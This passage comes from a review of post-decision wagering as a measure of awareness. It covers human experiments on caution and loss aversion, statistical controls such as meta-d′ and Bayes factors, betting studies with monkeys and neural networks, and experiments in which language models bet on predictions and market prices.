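To measure caution separately, Dienes and Seth asked 50 of the students what they would pay for one of ten tickets in a lottery with a £10 prize, and in another with a £100 prize. A person who cared only about the average result would pay £1 and £10. Paying less indicates risk aversion, a preference for a certain amount over a gamble with the same average. Risk aversion is broader than loss aversion, since people can dislike a gamble even when they can't lose by it. Among the students who staked sweets, the more risk-averse ones had lower type 2 sensitivity (the correlation between ticket price and sensitivity was 0.52). The students who gave ratings showed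 no reliable relation. Staking sweets therefore made cautious students look less aware of what they knew.

The risk-averse students were less accurate than the others when they staked high. If caution had only raised their betting criterion, they would have staked high only when very sure, and should have been especially accurate on those answers. Dienes and Seth suggest that a cautious person may be most anxious when staking high. Anxiety would also fit the fall in sensitivity that Fleming and Dolan found with £10 stakes, though neither experiment measured it.

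In a second experiment, 30 more students used a no-loss gamble. Each student judged a string, then shuffled two face-down cards, one marked "SWEET" and the other "NO SWEET", and picked one. The student could bet on the card, winning a sweet if it was the "SWEET" one, or on the judgement, winning a sweet if it was right, and lost nothing either way. Students with no preference were told to bet on the card, so a bet on the judgement should have meant that the student thought it more than 50% likely to be right. In the first experiment, a student who was guessing could stake either amount.

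| Response | Share of low-confidence responses | Accuracy on those trials | Gain in accuracy on the other trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sweets | 63% | about 61% | 10.5 points |
| "Guess" or "sure" | 46% | about 59% | 15.2 points |
| Card or own judgement | 28% | 58% | 17 points |

(The approximate figures follow from the group averages.)

How people expressed their confidence greatly affected how much unconscious knowledge they appeared to have. In every 100 judgements, the students who staked sweets gave about seven more right answers at the low stake than guessing would have produced. The surplus was about four for students who said "guess" and about two for those who took the card. The comparison is rough because these were different students and the card group did somewhat better overall, but it suggests that most of what a low stake seems to reveal is knowledge that people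 have but decline to bet on.

The 58% is still reliably above chance, and it is better evidence of unconscious knowledge than any low stake. The students could not have taken the card to avoid a loss, and they were choosing between two ways of winning a sweet, so a loose use of the word "guess" can't explain the result. In *No-loss gambling shows the speed of the unconscious*, Mealor and Dienes used an improved version of the method and again found accuracy above chance when people bet on a random process. People also took longer over those judgements than over the ones they were willing to bet on, so they don't seem to have answered carelessly.

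Students may have taken the card even when they had some confidence in their judgement. A student who is 55% sure may prefer a card whose chances she knows exactly. Dienes and Seth point out that people can also misunderstand random processes, and a student who has turned over several blank cards may feel that a sweet is due. Students also had little to lose by choosing badly. The average student took the card on 28% of 60 trials when her own judgements were 58% accurate, and so gave up little more than one sweet in the whole session. The experiment is evidence that people have a small amount of knowledge they do not know they have, and even that amount could shrink with stronger incentives.

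Dienes and Seth also report that risk aversion was unrelated to the results of the no-loss gamble, with a correlation of 0.04. They say this rules out any correlation above 0.11, but a sample of 30 people is too small for that precision. The method that matches their other intervals gives a range of about −0.33 to 0.39 for the true value. The corresponding correlation for sweets was 0.32, which is based on the difference in accuracy, whereas the 0.52 was based on type 2 sensitivity. The gap between 0.32 and 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The better reason to trust the no-loss gamble is that its design leaves the student nothing to lose.

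Overgaard, Timmermans and colleagues (2010) objected to the whole comparison because they considered both stakes and confidence ratings less suitable for studying consciousness than asking people directly about their experience. In their reply, *Subjective measures of implicit knowledge that go beyond confidence*, Dienes, Scott and Seth agreed that confidence ratings are incomplete and recommended also asking people what they based a judgement on and whether a string felt familiar. Neither side argued that stakes were the better measure.

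### Subtracting caution from a card game

If caution lowers stakes, an experimenter might measure each person's caution to see whether it explains all of the low bets. Wang, Krajbich and colleagues (2012) tried this in *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making*, using a new version of the Iowa gambling task. In two experiments, 16 and then 20 students chose among four decks and staked $25 or $50 in play money on each card. The researchers told them beforehand how often good and bad decks paid out, but not which deck was which. Once a student had taken six to eight cards in a row from a good deck, the computer reassigned the decks, so each student could discover a good deck many times instead of only once, as in the original game.

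In a separate task, the students saw the probability that a deck was good and chose a stake. This showed how sure each student had to be before betting $50. For the card game, the researchers calculated the probability that the chosen deck was good, given all the cards the student had seen. They could then predict each stake from that probability and the student's caution.

The students bet high less often than predicted, even after several cards from the good deck. In the easier version of the first experiment, they always bet $50 when the screen showed a 70% chance that the deck was good, but did so less than 65% of the time when the cards they had seen implied the same chance. Wang and colleagues concluded that risk aversion explained part of the delay between choosing well and betting high, and that people can to some extent choose well without being fully aware of why.

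The remainder may not reflect a lack of awareness. The prediction assumes that a student who has seen enough evidence for 70% confidence is 70% confident. A student who forgets some cards, or gives recent ones too little weight, may be only 55% confident and fully aware of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what the students believed. They had also told the students that the best strategy was to explore at $25 and switch to $50 once they noticed which deck was most likely to pay. This gave the students a reason to bet the lower amount while they gathered evidence, a reason they didn't have when the probability was on the screen.

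Students' caution with stated probabilities also did not predict their caution in the card game. The correlation was 0.19 for the easier versions of the two tasks and −0.15 for the harder ones. Caution was more consistent within each task, with a correlation between the easier and harder versions of 0.50 for the card game and 0.72 for stated probabilities. Wang and colleagues suggest that people have a feeling of risk, learned from experience, that is separate from their judgement of stated risks. A simpler possibility is that the card-game measure mostly reflects how quickly people learn and how well they remember. On either explanation, an experimenter can't measure caution in one task and subtract its effect from bets in another.

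### Betting more after a run of losses

Losses that have already happened can raise the stake. Studer, Limbrick-Oldfield and Clark (2014), in *'Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!'*, had students predict whether a simulated roulette wheel would stop on red or black. Nobody could know the answer, so knowledge could not explain any change in the students' bets. In the first experiment, 40 students rated their confidence in each of 90 predictions and won 10 pence when they were right. In the second, 39 others staked between 10 and 90 pence at even odds. The third repeated the ratings with another 40 students, who lost 10 pence when they were wrong and won nothing when they were right.

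The longer a student had been losing, the more likely he was to bet more than his own average. Each additional loss in a row multiplied the odds of a high bet by 1.32, so someone who bet high half the time after one loss would do so about 70% of the time after four. Winning streaks had no reliable effect on bets. Confidence did not change with the length of a winning or losing streak, though it was somewhat higher after a win than after a loss.

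These were separate groups, and the researchers excluded between 22% and 30% of the participants in each for giving the same response almost every time. A direct comparison of the three experiments still confirmed that losing streaks affected bets and confidence differently. The third experiment also makes it unlikely that the ratings stayed flat just because students in the first experiment had no money to lose.

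Gamblers call this behaviour chasing losses. Studer and colleagues prefer to explain it with prospect theory, the account of risky choice by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that made loss aversion famous. In that theory, people judge results from a reference point, and each further pound lost hurts less than the one before. A player who is £2 down and still compares his position with where he started therefore has relatively little to fear from another loss and much to gain from getting back to zero. Studer and colleagues cite work by Alex Imas in which the extra risk-taking disappeared once people had handed over the money they had lost. Another explanation is that a losing player thinks his luck must turn, but then his confidence should have risen too.

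Bets and confidence both rose after a long run of one colour, and students bet most when they predicted that the run would end, a common mistake about random sequences. A stake can therefore follow confidence in general and still change with the bettor's recent results. An experimenter who reveals the result after every bet could mistake a rise in stakes late in a losing session for growing confidence. Dienes and Seth avoided this problem in their experiment with sweets by withholding the results until the end.

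### If loss aversion is not universal

Psychologists and economists now disagree about how general loss aversion is. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) report in *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses* that evidence has accumulated against treating it as a fundamental regularity. Loss aversion can weaken or vanish when the amounts are small, and can reverse when the range of possible gains and losses changes. Students, who took part in most of the experiments described here, seem more averse to losses than the general public.

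The main results do not depend on the outcome of this debate. Fleming and Dolan's participants chose the high stake less often as it grew, although they identified the words equally well, and that holds whatever economists call their reluctance. Dienes and Seth measured caution by what students would pay for a lottery ticket, so their correlation doesn't depend on losses weighing more than gains. The debate does undermine the use of 2.74 as a standard correction. That figure is an average for 13 people betting up to £10, calculated with a formula based on a particular relationship between an amount of money and how much people value it.

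Stakes can also be hard to interpret when people are less averse to loss. If a man gives losses only 0.8 times the weight of gains, his threshold for staking high falls to 0.8/1.8, or 44%. With two possible answers, he is always at least 50% sure of the one he prefers, so he stakes high on everything, including pure guesses. The zero-correlation criterion would classify both him and a very cautious woman who always stakes low as unaware, because neither person's stakes vary with accuracy.

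## Controls and statistics needed to interpret a bet

An experimenter can use the design of the experiment and the analysis of the results to avoid mistaking caution or boldness for a lack of awareness, and to guard against several other errors.

### Six controls

The experimenter starts with bets whose chances are known. Before Clara judges any circles, he shows her a bag of seven red marbles and three blue ones and asks her to stake either two or ten counters on drawing a red one. He repeats this with other mixtures. If she stakes two counters when the chance is 70% and ten when it is 80%, he knows that a low stake on the circles may mean she is 70% sure rather than guessing. Ruffman and colleagues included conditions of this kind for children. The marble bets can't correct exactly for her caution, because caution with stated probabilities did not predict caution in Wang and colleagues'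 card game.

Next the experimenter checks that Clara understands the payoffs. Taking a low stake as a sign of ignorance assumes she has worked out that the high stake is better on average whenever she has any confidence. Dienes and Seth call this "a somewhat sophisticated train of reasoning" and doubt that people grasp it intuitively. The experimenter can ask how many counters she would lose if she staked ten on a wrong answer. If she doesn't know, her low stakes may reflect confusion. He should not ask which stake earns more in the long run, because the question might teach her to stake ten every time. In the no-loss gamble, Dienes and Seth had students shuffle and pick the cards so that the students could see the draw was random, and because they might dislike outcomes in which they had no active part.

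Researchers comparing groups should also measure risk attitude separately. If anxious patients stake less than healthy volunteers, researchers might conclude that the patients are less aware of what they know, when they are only more afraid of losing. Dienes and Seth measured risk attitude with questions about lottery tickets, which take a minute to ask. The students who staked sweets offered an average of £8.30 for two tickets with a combined expected value of £11, which indicates some risk aversion.

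An experimenter should also test each subject with several sizes of high stake. Fleming and Dolan's results suggest that the measured level of awareness might depend on the size of the stake. If each subject had only one size of high stake, the experimenter could mistake a difference between bold and timid people for an effect of the money.

Withholding the results until the end also keeps researchers from mistaking a reaction to recent losses for a change in confidence, and from crediting Clara with insight into her own answers when she has only learned which strings tend to win. If she sees that her bets on strings beginning with M usually win, she can stake high on those strings without considering how sure she is. Some tasks don't allow this control. Players of the Iowa gambling task can learn about the decks only from the results.

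Finally, the experimenter collects confidence ratings from the same people, so that he doesn't mistake reluctance to bet for lack of confidence. If Clara stakes two counters on an answer and rates it 70% likely to be right, she is being cautious. If she rates it 50%, the low stake is better evidence that she was guessing. But giving a rating can make her think harder about the next stake, as detailed questions seem to have done in the card game. He can reduce this risk by asking for ratings on only a random subset of trials, and only after she has bet.

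### Two hundred bets

Suppose Clara judges 200 pairs of circles under these conditions, with the following results:

| | High stake | Low stake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 84 | 56 | 140 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

She stakes high on 60% of her right answers (84 of 140) and 40% of her wrong ones (24 of 60). This 20-percentage-point difference shows that her stakes carry some information about her accuracy.

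Researchers usually convert the two percentages into positions on a bell curve. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so that z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(40%) is −0.25. Then

type 2 sensitivity = z(60%) − z(40%) = 0.51

betting criterion = −½ [z(60%) + z(40%)] = 0.

In these units, a positive criterion means caution and a negative one means boldness. If Clara is well calibrated, a signal detection model fitted to her results implies that she bets high when she is more than about 68% sure.

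The experimenter now raises the high stake, and Clara wants to be about 78% sure before she risks it. She sees the circles exactly as well as before and judges her own answers exactly as well. Only her criterion has moved, and the model predicts these results, rounded to whole trials:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes on right answers | 84 of 140 (60%) | 42 of 140 (30%) |
| High stakes on wrong answers | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |
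| Betting criterion | 0 | 0.82 |
| Type 2 sensitivity | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy at the low stake | 56 of 92 (61%) | 98 of 150 (65%) |
| Accuracy at the high stake | 84 of 108 (78%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |

The share of right answers on which Clara bets high, which Persaud, McLeod and Cowey emphasised, has halved. At the low stake, she originally gave 10 more right answers than coin tossing would produce, and now she gives 23 more. She has no unconscious knowledge, since in this model she is at least slightly confident in every answer, but by the guessing criterion it seems to have more than doubled.

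Type 2 sensitivity has changed much less, but it has still changed, although Clara's insight has not. Caution would leave the measure unaffected only if the strength of her evidence followed bell curves of equal width after right and wrong answers, which it doesn't in a signal detection model. Dienes and Seth mention that Evans and Azzopardi criticised the measure in 2007 because it varied with people's willingness to express confidence. In Dienes and Seth's own data, the correlation between the measure and that willingness was 0.23, too small to distinguish from chance.

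### Easy tasks and meta-d′

Type 2 sensitivity also depends on how hard the task is. Imagine a person with complete insight, in the sense that her stakes draw on all the evidence behind her answers. She sets her criterion so that she stakes high on 60% of her right answers. The signal detection model then gives these figures:

| Accuracy on the task | High stakes on wrong answers | Type 2 sensitivity |
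|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 0.29 |
| 70% | 35% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 21% | 1.07 |
| 90% | 7% | 1.74 |

When the circles are hard to tell apart, random variation often makes the evidence for a wrong answer as strong as the evidence for a right one, so a participant can't tell which answers to trust. When the circles are easy to tell apart, she makes most of her mistakes on weak evidence, so she knows when to be careful. Therefore, if patients who are 60% accurate have lower type 2 sensitivity than volunteers who are 80% accurate, that difference alone doesn't show that the patients have less insight.

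Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced a measure called meta-d′ in 2012 to correct for this. Ordinary d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures how well a person tells the stimuli apart. With 70% accuracy and no preference for left or right, Clara's d′ is 2 × z(70%), or 1.05. The researcher then calculates how large d′ would have to be for a person with complete insight to bet as Clara did, staking high on 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. This value, 0.85, is Clara's meta-d′. Dividing it by her actual d′ gives 0.81, so her stakes reflect about four fifths of the sensitivity behind her answers. Her more cautious bets give a meta-d′ of 0.86, and the small difference comes from rounding to whole trials.

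Because d′ and meta-d′ are in the same units, researchers can use the ratio to compare people who found the task easy with people who found it hard. But the ratio depends on the signal detection model and on having enough wrong answers. If Clara had staked high on 21 of her wrong answers instead of 24, her meta-d′ would have equalled her d′, and she would have seemed to miss none of the available evidence instead of a fifth of it.

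### A weak link is not a missing one

Psychologists often apply the zero-correlation criterion with Pearson's chi-square test, which compares the four counts in a table like Clara's with the counts expected if stakes and accuracy were unrelated. For her 200 trials, the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong is about 0.009.

Suppose Clara had stopped after 50 trials, with the same percentages. She would have staked high on 21 of 35 right answers and 6 of 15 wrong ones. The probability would be 0.19, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A careless experimenter would report that her stakes were unrelated to her accuracy, even though her insight is the same as before and 50 trials are too few to detect it.

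Persaud, McLeod and Cowey used the chi-square test in their wagering experiments. Szczepanowski (2010), in *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished*, objects that the test cannot accommodate partial independence between accuracy and betting. A patient with blindsight might be aware of an occasional pattern and bet at random on the others, so that his bets would be weakly related to his accuracy. The test has no hypothesis for this intermediate state. It checks only whether the data are incompatible with complete independence, so it will often fail to detect a weak relation.

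The same mistake has affected research on unconscious learning more widely. In experiments on contextual cueing, people search a screen for a target among distractors and gradually get faster on arrangements they have seen before. The experimenters then test whether people recognise those arrangements. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes an analysis by Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks of 67 such experiments, none of which had found significant awareness. Taken together, the results showed small but clear awareness. The average test had only about a one in five chance of detecting it.

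A confidence interval shows the problem by giving the range of values that fit the data. For Clara's 50 trials, the 95% interval for the difference between her two percentages runs from about −10 to 50 points, so her stakes might be useless or much more informative than the observed 20 points suggest. With 200 trials, the interval runs from about 5 to 35. Shanks gives a similar example from a published study in which the correlation between awareness and performance was not significant (r = 0.14). The interval ran from −0.42 to 0.62, so the true correlation could have been strong.

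Another remedy is a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The experimenter first has to specify how large a difference between the two percentages awareness would produce. Complete insight at 70% accuracy gives a difference of about 25 points, so he might expect a difference between 0 and 50 points, with small differences more likely than large ones. Clara's 50 trials are then only 1.7 times as probable if she is aware as they are if her stakes are unrelated to her accuracy. By convention, researchers want a factor of at least 3 before they draw a conclusion, so he should collect more data. Even if she had staked high equally often on right and wrong answers, 50 trials would have favoured no relationship by a factor of only about 1.9, compared with 3.4 for 200 trials.

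### Finding unconscious knowledge in noise

The guessing criterion carries a different risk, because the experimenter selects trials after seeing how the subject responded. Suppose a woman knows something about the answer on 100 of 200 trials and gets 90 of them right. On the other 100 she guesses and gets 50 right. She intends to bet high when she knows something and low when she guesses, but on one trial in five she places the wrong bet, through inattention or a passing doubt.

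Suppose a participant places 100 low stakes. Of these, 80 are on guesses, 40 of them right, and 20 are slips, in which she bet low on an answer she had conscious grounds for. Of the 20 slips, 18 are right, so her accuracy at the low stake is 58%. All of her knowledge is conscious, but the slips alone raise her accuracy above 50% and make her appear to have unconscious knowledge. Slips in the other direction put guesses among her high stakes, but they don't bring her low-stake accuracy back to 50%.

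In Dienes and Seth's no-loss gamble, students' judgements were right 58% of the time even when they bet on the card instead. Slips could explain the whole result if judgements based on conscious knowledge were 75% accurate and students mistakenly bet on the card for about one in nine of them. That rate isn't implausible for people making 60 similar choices, so the 58% is weaker evidence of unconscious knowledge than it first appears.

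Shanks shows that the problem also arises when researchers select people instead of trials. He reanalysed a contextual cueing experiment with 40 participants. They had to say which quarter of the screen a missing target belonged in, and guessing would have been right 25% of the time. In the first half of this test, 14 participants scored no better than that, although they had been about 116 milliseconds faster on the repeated arrangements. In the second half, nine of the 14 did better and two did worse, and the group's average rose by 8 percentage points, back above chance. Many had known something all along and had been unlucky in the first half, so a researcher who looked only at that half might well have wrongly concluded that these 14 had learned unconsciously.

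Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A very low score usually combines a fairly low true value with bad luck, and the bad luck does not carry over to another measurement. If both scores are in standard deviations from the group average, the expected score on one measure is the score on the other multiplied by the correlation between them. The 14 participants were 1.04 standard deviations below average in awareness, and the correlation between awareness and search speed was 0.10. Regression to the mean alone would therefore put them only 0.10 standard deviations below average in search speed, which is compatible with their actual speed. In the extreme case, if an experimenter sorted people into "aware" and "unaware" by tossing a coin, the "unaware" group would perform as well as everyone else.

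Shanks applied the argument to a well-known claim by Sklar and colleagues that people can do subtraction unconsciously. In one of their experiments, 34 of 42 participants scored above 50% on a test of whether they could see the hidden sums. The researchers excluded 25 people and found an effect of the sums in the other 17. Shanks reproduced this pattern in a simulation where a single source of knowledge, plus random error, produced both the effect and the awareness scores. He argues that the result can be explained without unconscious arithmetic, but he doesn't claim to have disproved that people can do it.

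Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin disputed the criticism in 2021, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* defends it. Others have tried to make the selection safer. Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, propose classifying people as unaware only if a Bayes factor gives positive evidence that they lack the knowledge. This would exclude many people whose low scores are inconclusive. For selecting trials, Dienes suggests testing the results against a range of values that allows for measurement error, instead of against exactly zero awareness. In the example of the woman who slips, 58% accuracy would not count as evidence of unconscious knowledge under this test, but 70% might.

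Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer reject selecting trials altogether. They argue from signal detection theory that this picks out trials on which the evidence happened to favour neither answer, even if the person can generally tell the stimuli apart quite well. Clara's low stakes fall on trials where random variation left her evidence near the midpoint, so the experimenter can learn little from them about whether the circles were too faint for her to judge consciously.

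The safest design avoids having to select trials or people by their awareness. In the 1890s, Boris Sidis did this by placing cards so far away that people saw only a blur, yet they named the characters on them more accurately than chance. When an experimenter must select, Shanks recommends using one measure of awareness to choose the trials or people and an independent one to check them. Ratings collected alongside bets could provide this check. If Clara's ratings distinguish right from wrong answers among her low-stake trials, she had some conscious knowledge on those trials.

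### Whether betting carries over to a new task

Monkeys can't give ratings, so researchers need another way to find out what their bets are based on. Shields, Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Confidence judgments by humans and rhesus monkeys*, had two monkeys and a group of people classify patterns as dense or sparse and then choose how much to bet. Larger bets offered a larger reward but risked a longer timeout. With two levels of risk, the monkeys bet appropriately, and one performed almost exactly like the humans. With three levels, neither used the scale as people did.

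The monkeys received no feedback on their classifications, but they could still learn from the rewards and timeouts that followed their bets. A monkey might learn that risky bets on patterns of medium density tend to end in a timeout, and bet safely whenever it sees such a pattern. Because those patterns are also the hardest to classify, its bets would then match its accuracy even if it had no sense of being unsure.

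Researchers can test whether an animal bets on its own confidence or has only learned which patterns earn rewards by giving it a new task with unfamiliar stimuli. If it bets on its confidence, it should bet sensibly from the beginning. Otherwise, it will have to start learning again. The first few trials matter most, because the animal can soon learn about the new stimuli too.

Lisa Son and Nate Kornell had trained rhesus monkeys to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks. *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2006) found that the betting carried over immediately to another perceptual task and to a test of working memory. In the memory test, a monkey saw a series of photographs and then had to pick one of them from nine pictures. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys’ Ability to Reflect on their Thoughts May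 Have Implications for Infants*, a risky bet won or lost three tokens, while a safe bet always earned one. The monkeys exchanged their tokens for food. They made risky bets more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

A learned preference for particular patterns can't easily explain this result, since the photographs had nothing in common with the earlier stimuli. But the monkeys could still have relied on another learned cue. If a monkey tends to hesitate before wrong answers, it could learn to make the safer bet after any slow response, and this habit would also work in a new task. To test for this, researchers can check whether the bets still predict accuracy among answers that took equally long.

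The payoffs also limit what a safe bet can show. A monkey that is right with probability p gains 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tokens on average from a risky bet, which beats the one safe token only if p is above two thirds. With nine pictures, a guess is right 11% of the time, so a monkey that is 50% sure knows much more than one that is guessing, but it should still play safe. Dienes and Seth note that monkeys in these betting studies were well above chance when they made the lowest bet, which satisfies the guessing criterion. But a monkey fully aware of its moderate confidence would produce the same result under these payoffs.

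Later experiments suggest that monkeys' bets can be more finely graded than those in the study by Shields and colleagues. In *Strategic and Graduated, Retrospective and Prospective Metacognitive Judgments by Monkeys*, monkeys staked small, medium or large numbers of tokens in ways that tended to increase their rewards and limit their risk, though accuracy wasn't the only influence on their stakes. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports that four monkeys showed their confidence by how long they would wait for a reward, and that these waiting times predicted accuracy in both perception and memory, with no reliable difference between the two. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* also describes evidence from experiments without betting, in which monkeys tended to decline a memory test after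 a long delay or when the experimenters had given them nothing to remember.

### Networks that learned to wager

Even bets based on a subject's own internal states may not show awareness. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, trained a small neural network (a program of connected units that learns from examples) to recognise the digits 0 to 9. They then added a second network, which had no part in recognising digits and received only the first network's internal activity as input.

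In one simulation, the second network learned to reconstruct the state of all 35 units in the first network from the activity of just five. After 50 to 100 rounds of training, it did this better than the first network recognised digits. The first network's internal activity had therefore become informative about its overall state while that network was still making many mistakes. In the other simulation, the second network had to wager on whether the first was right, which meant distinguishing internal states that led to right answers from those that led to wrong ones. Dienes and Seth cite this work as proof that simple learning programs can wager advantageously without being conscious.

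Cleeremans and colleagues think their networks illustrate part of what consciousness requires. In their view, a system becomes conscious by learning about its own representations of the world, and the second network does this in a limited way. But they also say that a conscious system must learn this by itself as it develops, and must care about what happens to it. They said no artificial system of the time could meet these conditions. So even someone who accepts their theory has no reason to count the wagers as evidence of awareness.

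A person or a monkey could have a similar mechanism that learns which internal states tend to precede right answers and adjusts the stakes accordingly. Without feedback, this mechanism couldn't learn during the experiment, but it could still use what it had learned in everyday life. The transfer test would detect a mechanism tied to a single task, as the digit network's wagers presumably were, but a mechanism trained on many tasks might pass it.

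## Asking a language model to place bets

A language model owns nothing, so it bets by writing a number as its stake. The prompt gives it a balance, some rules and an instruction to finish with as much as possible. Winning or losing does not change the model. At most, the experimenter reports the result in the next message, and the model can use it for the rest of the conversation.

A payoff described in a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, unlike a reward in training. During training, developers score the model's outputs and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely, which can change all its later answers. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for the probability that a patient has some condition, and a second version that also tells the model that the squared error of its estimate will count as a loss. The two versions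 differ only by a few sentences, and the model gains nothing from a good score.

### What could make a fictional stake informative

A person's stake is informative partly because she doesn't want to lose money, but a model's stake can be informative even if the model has no such preference. For this to happen, the model's internal state must differ between answers that are likely to be right and answers that aren't, and the instruction to win must make the stake depend on that difference. The model has also learned from a lot of text in which people bet heavily on what they are sure of, so it may vary its stakes by imitating that pattern.

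The model may instead estimate a probability and calculate a stake from it, in which case the experimenter could have just asked for the probability. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) works similarly, but uses a formula instead of a language model to convert each probability into a stake. Its stakes give no information about confidence beyond what the probabilities already gave. Asking a model to choose its own stake is therefore useful only if the stake predicts accuracy better than a plain percentage does.

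### Coins for predicting other models

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted whether six other models would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. The predictors saw each question and a short description of each answering model, but not its name. In one condition, they only predicted whether the answer would be right. In the other, they also bet on each prediction at even odds, staking between 1 and 100,000 coins from a starting balance of a million "LLMCoin". The questions came in four rounds of 25, and after each of the first three rounds the predictors learned the results and, if betting, their new balance. Each predictor completed three runs per condition, which gave 5,400 predictions in each condition.

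The predictors were right 81.5% of the time when they bet and 79.1% when they didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .089). The more interesting result is how accuracy varied with the stake:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to under 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

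The predictors staked more than 10,000 coins on 47% of their right predictions and 23% of their wrong ones, so the size of a stake gave some information about whether the prediction was right.

At even odds, a bettor normally has no reason to stake more on an answer it is 90% sure of than on one it is 60% sure of, but here the limited budget gave it one. Each predictor made 150 predictions a round (25 questions for six models), and its total stakes could not exceed its balance, so a million coins allowed an average of only about 6,700 per prediction. To win the most on average, it should have staked 100,000 coins on each of the nine or ten predictions it was surest of and a single coin on nearly all the others. The predictors spread their coins far more evenly, but a limited budget still forces a bettor to rank its predictions, so this design is better than letting it stake any amount it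 likes.

Large stakes may also partly reflect late rounds, because the budget grew. The average balance was 4.3 million coins by the start of the last round, enough to stake about 29,000 on every prediction. Accuracy also rose, from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last, as the predictors learned from the results. If stake size had depended only on the round, and the largest stakes had all come last, bets above 10,000 coins would have been right about 86% of the time and smaller bets about 78%, a gap of 8 percentage points. The real gap was 14 points, so the rounds could explain at most a little over half of it. They can't explain why the largest bets were right 99% of the time. In the other direction, one Qwen run staked a single coin on every prediction in its first round. Those 150 bets are a sixth of all the smallest ones, and their size doesn't distinguish one prediction from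 another.

The task was also easier than it looks. Four of the six answering models got at least 90% of the questions right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. Someone who always predicted success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, which is better than the predictors did overall in either condition. Much of what the predictors learned was probably which models were weak. A predictor could also have matched the 99% accuracy of its best bets by recognising a strong model and a suitable type of question, because the three most accurate models were right 99% of the time on questions with a numerical answer. That is a good reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that a model knows which of its own answers to hard questions are wrong.

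Todasco also reports that accuracy improved more over the rounds when the predictors were betting, by 12.0 points compared with 2.9 without betting. Nearly half of that difference is because the betting runs started 4.1 points lower. The prompts also differed in more than the stakes, since the model was described as a "careful forecaster" in one and an "expert gambler" in the other.

The biggest gap in the design is the lack of a condition that required a probability. Todasco shows that a prediction with a stake is more informative than a bare yes or no, but a prediction with a percentage would be too. The experiment gives no reason to prefer coins to percentages, and the missing condition would have been very easy to add.

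### Betting against a market price

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) collected both probabilities and bets from seven models. They used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They first measured each model's beliefs without showing it anyone else's forecast, both as a stated probability and as the token probability of "T" (it will happen) against "F". In a separate conversation, they showed the model a market price, gave it $100 and told it to bet.

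A price of 50% means that a ticket paying $1 if the event happens costs 50 cents. Suppose a model believes the event is 70% likely. The best bet depends on how much it is supposed to value money, and the prompt specified this in one of two ways. Under linear utility, every dollar is worth the same. A dollar buys two tickets, which pay $1.40 on average, so the model should stake all $100. Under logarithmic utility, doubling one's money is always worth the same amount and losing everything is infinitely bad. The table shows what each stake is worth, with the last column giving the certain sum that a logarithmic bettor would find equally good:

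| Stake | Money if right | Money if wrong | Average | Equivalent certain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100.0 |
| $20 | $120 | $80 | $108 | $106.3 |
| $40 | $140 | $60 | $116 | $108.6 |
| $60 | $160 | $40 | $124 | $105.6 |
| $80 | $180 | $20 | $132 | $93.1 |
| $100 | $200 | $0 | $140 | $0 |

The best stake is $40. It follows from the Kelly criterion, which *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) gives as

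f = p − (1 − p)/o,

where f is the share of one's money to stake, p is the probability of winning and o is the profit on each dollar if the bet wins. With p = 0.7 and o = 1, f is 0.4.

A model might bet badly because it can't do this calculation, so Pal and colleagues began with a fair coin, for which every model can give the probability of heads. They priced heads at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash staked exactly the right amount every time. Six of the seven models always chose the right side. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, a small model.

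On the Metaculus questions, the models' bets often didn't match their beliefs. A model should bet on "yes" if its probability is above the price and on "no" if it is below. No model did so more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than staking nothing would have been. The side a model took under one kind of utility still agreed closely with the side it took under the other (a correlation of about 90%), so the models were not choosing sides at random.

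### Whether the price explains the gap

The models first gave their estimates without seeing a price. The betting prompt then included the price and a request for a new estimate. At least 100 people had contributed to each forecast, so a model might well have good reason to revise its estimate.

But moving its estimate toward the price would not normally make a model switch sides. If it starts at 70%, is shown a price of 50% and settles on 60%, it should still bet on "yes", but with less money. It should bet on "no" only if its new estimate is below the price. An estimate very close to the price could fall on either side of it by chance, and the prompt required a bet even then. Chance alone, however, would not make the bets agree so well across the two kinds of utility.

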